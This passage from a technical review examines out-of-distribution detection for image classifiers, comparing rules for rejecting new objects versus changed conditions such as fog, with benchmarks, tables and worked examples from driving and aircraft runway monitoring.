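Only boxiness matters, so it is the whole semantic space. Suppose wooden crates appear on the road, with features centred at $(2,4,0)$, along with foggy cars, centred at $(2,0,4)$. Both are exactly as boxy as ordinary cars, so the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for all three. At each centre, it gives "car" a probability of 0.9997. No score computed from these outputs can detect crates or fog. A density fitted to all three features detects each with an AUROC of about 0.98, but it scores them identically, so it can't distinguish crates from foggy cars.

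Suppose the builders add trees as a third class, centred at $(-2,4,0)$. Trees differ from pedestrians in wood grain, so wood grain becomes part of the semantic space. At the centre of the crates, the classifier now gives "car" and "tree" a probability of 0.5 each, so the MSP can flag the crates, though it still misses fog. The crates haven't changed, but adding trees to the training labels has turned them from a covariate shift into a semantic one.

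Long and colleagues prove the general result for a linear classifier whose classes follow Gaussian distributions of equal spread, under a few further assumptions about training. If a new class and a known class have the same average within $\mathcal S$, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution.

A test of this idea on real images used a ResNet-18 and the dog breeds of ImageNet. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes. Another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. Both were then tested on detecting 26 unfamiliar breeds. With separate breeds, ten detection scores had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.75. With the breeds merged, all ten fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. The second network could still detect new kinds of object, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.82. Two of the ten scores measure distances between features,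 so the loss wasn't limited to the classifier's final outputs.

Long and colleagues conclude that tests of classifier-based detectors should include only new classes that differ from the known ones within the semantic space. This makes comparisons between such detectors fairer, but it poorly defines what a detector should catch. If the second network labels an unfamiliar breed "dog", the label is correct and accepting it does no harm, whereas labelling a crate "car" is an error, and possibly a dangerous one. The theory treats the two cases alike because it describes what the classifier learned to distinguish, not whether its label is right. For the driving camera, a crate should count as semantic shift whenever "crate" is missing from the training labels, even if the classifier can't distinguish crates from a known class.

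The result also applies only to detectors built on a classifier trained on ID data alone, so a density fitted to a pretrained encoder's features may still react to crates.

### Measuring how far each shift goes

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the search for an exact boundary between ID and OOD images to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains someone can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, instead sorts images by how much of each kind of shift they show.

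One method measures semantic and covariate shift separately by multiplying CLIP's feature vectors by a matrix and treating the first half of the result as semantic and the second half as covariate. The matrix is learned from text because text is easy to edit. Changing "a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog" should change only the covariate half, and changing it to "a photo of a cat" should change only the semantic half. Since CLIP places images and their captions close together, the same matrix also divides image features. An image's semantic and covariate shifts are its distances, in the corresponding halves, from similar ImageNet-1K images.

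The division works fairly well. When Long and colleagues used CLIP to classify ImageNet-1K images, accuracy was 70.1% with the full features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. But 7.3% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the covariate half still contains some information about the object.

They sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift. To vary the style more, they also generated images of the same kinds of object in 51 styles, such as watercolour and papercut. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points per level, for detectors based on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

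| Detector | ImageNet-21K, semantic | ImageNet-21K, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

More semantic shift made detection easier for every method, though only slightly for RankFeat. Covariate shift could make detection harder or easier. On ImageNet-21K, a less familiar style usually made outliers harder to detect, which Long and colleagues attribute to the style interfering with the network's ability to recognise the content. The generated images had more extreme styles, and several detectors began to score the style itself as out of distribution. On these images, a step in style raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC about as much as a step in content,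 so a low score could easily come from either.

The generated images are an imperfect check because detectors also react to traces left by the image generator. The ImageNet-21K results have a different problem, because semantic and covariate shift tend to occur together in that dataset. Only 898 images combine the highest level of semantic shift with the lowest level of covariate shift, and none has the reverse combination.

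Long and colleagues use the two distances to sort test images, but a camera could also use them as separate scores, where fog would raise one and a pallet would raise the other. This would require no example images of fog or pallets, although CLIP would have to represent both. Someone would also have to write the text that separates objects from conditions. A snow-covered road counts as a covariate shift if "in the snow" is on the list of styles, but as a semantic shift if "snow" is on the list of objects.

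## Should changed conditions be flagged or tolerated?

A car that can tell fog from a pallet still needs a rule for handling fog. Clearly, the detector should reject the pallet, because every label the software could give it is wrong. In fog, the right labels are available, but the software may not assign them. Researchers have defended three rules: reject every frame that departs from the training data, accept changed conditions and reject only new objects, or reject whatever the deployed model gets wrong.

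### Rejecting every departure

The argument for rejecting foggy images is that nobody has shown the network works on them. Tests on clear street scenes measure its error rate only in clear conditions. It might label foggy streets just as well, but those tests give no evidence that it does.

Safety engineers often deal with this problem by declaring the conditions a system is built for, called its operational design domain, and monitoring whether the system stays within them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply this idea to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their domain requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway. The monitor should therefore reject a foggy image even if the software would have found the runway. Keser and colleagues also count changed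 conditions as OOD, as do Hsu and colleagues in their tests of Generalized ODIN.

As Li and colleagues argue, a model built to ignore lighting is unsuited to detecting changes in lighting. Flagging changed conditions therefore requires a method other than the classifier.

The results in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) fit this argument. Averly and Chao used the MSP to reject sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

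| Classifier | Sketches labelled correctly | Sketches accepted | Renditions labelled correctly | Renditions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 78.4% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The MSP gets worse at flagging the changed images as the classifiers get better at recognising them. With the best classifier, the MSP accepts renditions slightly more often than ordinary photographs.

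Dario and colleagues likewise recommend that a monitor for unusual inputs examine only the inputs, because an odd value inside the network could come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one. Keser and colleagues' monitor follows this recommendation because its encoder is separate from the network that labels the road, although some encoders are also largely insensitive to fog.

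### The cost in false alarms

A detector that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. At the threshold used for FPR95, it rejects 5% of ID frames, which produces 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, before any smoothing over time. Without smoothing, reducing this to one an hour would require a threshold that accepts 99.997% of ID frames. FPR95 doesn't show how many outliers the detector would accept at this stricter requirement.

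Smoothing could help a lot or hardly at all. Suppose the car reacts only after five rejections in a row. If the frames were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 90 hours. But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an unusual shopfront that scores low in one frame will probably score low until the car has passed it. If the 1,800 rejections came in runs of 20 frames, there would be 90 runs an hour, and the five-frame rule would stop none of them. The actual length of the runs depends on the video, and tests on separate photographs can't measure it. Waiting for the fifth frame also takes 0.4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.5 metres in that time.

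Changed conditions can add far more rejections than this. In an hour of dense fog, a detector that reliably flags fog rejects nearly all 36,000 frames. Under the strict rule these are correct detections, but if the software labels foggy streets well, the car has needlessly lost an hour of driving.

### Accepting familiar classes in any condition

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that rejecting covariate-shifted images contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. They built three benchmarks for a setting where images of known classes count as in-distribution whatever they look like, and the detector should reject only new classes.

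| Benchmark | Training images | Known classes, changed appearance | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers, digits from another collection (USPS) | Letters (notMNIST), clothing | Textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-10 images, the same classes from ImageNet | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, clothing, textures, damaged CIFAR-100 images |
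| COVID | Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | Digits, textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |

Existing detectors did badly. With only MNIST digits as ID, the MSP separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.888. This fell to 0.325 when house numbers and USPS digits also counted as ID. The added images make up 78% of the enlarged ID set, so if Yang and colleagues simply pooled the sets, the MSP's AUROC for the added digits alone was about 0.17. The MSP would then have rated a letter in the familiar black-and-white style as more like the training data than a digit in a new style in about five out of six pairs.

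Outlier exposure is a risky remedy here, since it can make a classifier less accurate on damaged images, which this setting requires it to handle. Yang and colleagues instead propose a score called SEM, which tries to cancel the effect of style. It assumes that the features $x$ of an image consist of independent semantic and non-semantic parts, $x_s$ and $x_n$, so that $p(x)=p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

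$$\text{SEM}(x)=\log p(x_s)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n).$$

They model $p(x)$ by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the features from the network's last layers. They model $p(x_n)$ by fitting another to the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel, which reflect brightness, contrast and texture more than content. They also fine-tune the network to assign a lower style density to altered copies of the training images, such as blends of two images.

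Suppose an ordinary digit has a log-density of $-10$ and a style log-density of $-4$, so its SEM is $-6$. A house number's unfamiliar style lowers both values by 20, to $-30$ and $-24$, which leaves the SEM at $-6$. A letter in the familiar style has values of $-25$ and $-4$, so its SEM is $-21$. Plain density ranks the letter as more normal than the house number, and SEM reverses the order.

This works only if an unusual style lowers both densities equally. If a texture photograph has a log-density of $-35$ and a style log-density of $-40$, its SEM is $5$, higher than that of an ordinary digit. An unusual style can therefore raise an image's SEM. The AUROCs on DIGITS are consistent with this weakness.

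| Outliers | MSP, only MNIST as ID | MSP, all digits as ID | SEM, only MNIST as ID | SEM, all digits as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.888 | 0.325 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Clothing | 0.994 | 0.397 | 0.950 | 0.802 |
| Textures | 0.993 | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.522 | 0.942 | 0.693 |

SEM is much better than the MSP when all digits count as ID, but when only MNIST counts, it is worse on everything except letters. On the COVID benchmark, SEM accepted 2% of CT scans but 86% of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On OBJECTS, its advantage was small, with 87.0% of CIFAR-100 images accepted, compared with 89.4% for the MSP.

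Most of SEM's gain on near-OOD images also comes from the density of the last-layer features rather than from cancelling style. On DIGITS, that density alone had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.873, and subtracting the style density raised it only to 0.885. The subtraction raised the far-OOD average more, from 0.608 to 0.697.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger case against the usual benchmarks. With only MNIST as in-distribution data, the style density alone had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all six outlier sets. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly using only style and ignoring what the images show. MNIST is an extreme case because its style is so uniform.

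The full-spectrum rule is weak because a model may fail to find the correct label even when one exists. Networks trained only on MNIST tend to classify house numbers poorly, yet rejecting a house number counts as an error on the benchmark. In Averly and Chao's tests, the ResNet-50 mislabeled three out of four sketches, so accepting every sketch would mean acting on those wrong labels.

### Rejecting what the model gets wrong

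Averly and Chao propose making the decision depend on the deployed classifier $f$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the detector should

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } f(x)=y,\qquad \text{reject } x \text{ if } f(x)\neq y.$$

A detector should always reject new classes, since the classifier has no correct label for them. It should accept a known object in changed conditions, such as a car in fog, if the classifier still recognises it, and reject it otherwise. This rule amounts to rejecting all changed conditions if the classifier always fails in them, and accepting all of them if it never does.

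This rule also applies to ordinary images. Guglielmo and Masana measured 76.2% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, so the model mislabels nearly a quarter of the ID test images. The usual tests count rejecting any of these images as a false alarm. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the model labels correctly. This allows a stricter threshold, and all five scores they tested with a ResNet-50 then rejected more new classes.

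They found that the MSP was generally the best of the five at detecting misclassified images, both ordinary and covariate-shifted. None was clearly best at detecting new classes. This agrees with Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's finding that the MSP does better when the task is to catch every wrong prediction. It makes sense because classifiers are trained to give the correct class a high probability.

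Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on changed images, the easier it is to separate its correct labels from its mistakes. They measured this separation with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that have correct labels with the share of correctly labelled images that the detector accepts. But F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector does nothing. If the classifier labels a fraction $a$ of the images correctly, accepting everything gives

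$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

For renditions, this is 0.53 with the ResNet-50 and 0.93 with CLIP ViT-L/14. Some of the reported trend is therefore built into the measure.

Joris Guérin and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. According to Dario and colleagues, Guérin's team defined a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, and showed that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for finding inputs outside that scope. A model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The proxy still has some use, since Keser and colleagues' networks labelled Indian streets more accurately when the density was higher.

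TASTE, the score of Kozyra and Reinert, tries to measure whether a change matters to the model. If the data shift from density $p$ to density $q$, the average score is

$$-\int q(x)\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla r(x)\,dx,\qquad r(x)=\log q(x)-\log p(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ shows which changes to the pixels would alter the classifier's output, and $\nabla r$ shows how the data have moved.

Kozyra and Reinert tested this with a network trained on MNIST digits with a wide black border. Moving the digits within the border barely changed the network's accuracy or the TASTE score. Rotating the digits lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Density scores did not distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one.

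The results on larger benchmarks are harder to interpret. TASTE had an AUROC of 0.619 on damaged CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.626 for the energy score. But this test counts every damaged image as OOD, even if the classifier labels it correctly, so a score that harmless damage doesn't affect should do poorly on it. A better test would measure how well each score detects the classifier's errors.

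New objects are a more serious problem for TASTE. If a network labels a pallet "road" and its output doesn't change with whatever makes the pallet unusual, TASTE's score may stay near zero. Kozyra and Reinert also warn that their guarantees apply to averages and don't ensure reliable decisions on single images.

The definition also has practical drawbacks. Nobody knows the correct labels once the network is deployed, so the detector has to predict errors from indirect signs. Updating the model can change which frames should be rejected, so developers have to validate the detector again after each update. They also have to decide which mistakes are serious enough to reject a whole frame, because a driving network labels millions of pixels.

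### Detecting new objects while conditions drift

A detector that tolerates fog still has to detect pallets in foggy images, and a threshold chosen in clear weather may not work for them. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same blur, noise or weather effect, at the highest severity, to both ID images and outliers. The task was to find the outliers among images that all looked unusual. The table gives average AUROCs over five outlier sets for an ImageNet classifier.

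| Detector | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| KNN | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

KNN and Mahalanobis, which compare new images with clean training images, became worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues' method, DART, beat the next best method by 9.04 percentage points. Its FPR95 was 19%, compared with 59% for ODIN.

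DART doesn't use the training data. It keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors for recent ID images and recent outliers. For an image at distance $d_I$ from the ID prototype and $d_O$ from the outlier prototype, the score is

$$1-\frac{d_I}{d_I+d_O}.$$

DART forms its first prototypes by splitting a batch of images into two groups by their MSP. For each later batch, it scores the images, splits them at the point that best separates the two groups, and discards those far from their group's prototype. It then moves each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores. Because a bad split could swap the prototypes, it also checks them regularly against the MSP and swaps them back if necessary.

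For example, suppose the prototypes are at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, a car is at $(1,0)$ and a pallet is at $(3,0)$. The car's score is 0.75 and the pallet's is 0.25. Fog moves both images by $(0,10)$, which changes the scores to 0.51 and 0.49 if the prototypes stay where they are. If the prototypes move by the same amount, the scores return to 0.75 and 0.25.

The average combines very different results across test sets. On ImageNet-O, whose new classes were chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, DART's AUROC on damaged images was only 0.666, compared with 0.658 for the best earlier method, while on the other four sets it was at least 0.93. Images of scenes, wildlife or textures share a style and subject matter that a single average can capture, so DART may partly be learning to recognise the source of the outliers. In a test that mixed outliers from all five sets and used a different classifier,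 its AUROC was 0.681. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, an earlier method, OODD, had a higher AUROC than DART on damaged images (0.836 compared with 0.777), although DART's FPR95 was slightly lower.

In the main tests, outliers made up half of every batch. A driving camera might record none for hours, but DART would still divide each batch into two groups, so its outlier prototype could drift towards ordinary streets that look slightly unusual. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes. They report that tracking stays reliable with only 1% outliers if the prototypes are well placed at the start, but a single pallet after an hour of ordinary driving would be a harder test.

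### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues combine several kinds of check instead of choosing one rule. Their runway detector has three monitors in series:

- **Operating conditions.** Using the aircraft's instruments, the monitor checks that its position and angle are within fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
- **Unusual images.** The monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
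- **Likely errors.** The monitor compares the network's raw outputs for each detected runway with those recorded for correct detections in training.

They applied the limits on position and angle to the training data too, and kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 images that met them, so that the network trained only on the approaches it was meant for.

The declared domain excludes fog, but the images come with no weather data, so the first monitor can't check for it. That leaves only the other two monitors to detect fog. To test them, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and brighter light to 2,212 test images, leaving the recorded position and angle unchanged.

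Even simple image checks can produce many false alarms. If the monitor rejected a different 1% of ordinary images for each of the four properties, it would reject 4% in total. The last three nautical miles of a normal landing take 90 seconds at 120 knots. At 10 images a second, the monitor would reject 36 of 900 images.

Dario and colleagues evaluate all three monitors by the consequences of their decisions, using measures that Guérin and colleagues introduced. Suppose the network is wrong on 40 of the 900 images, and a monitor rejects 30 of those and 36 of the other 860. The 30 count towards the monitor's safety gain, the 10 it misses towards the residual hazard, and the 36 towards the availability cost. These measures follow the model-specific rule, but the operating-conditions monitor follows the strict one. If the aircraft rolls 12 degrees and the network still finds the runway, that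 monitor rejects the image, as it was designed to, and the rejection adds to the availability cost.
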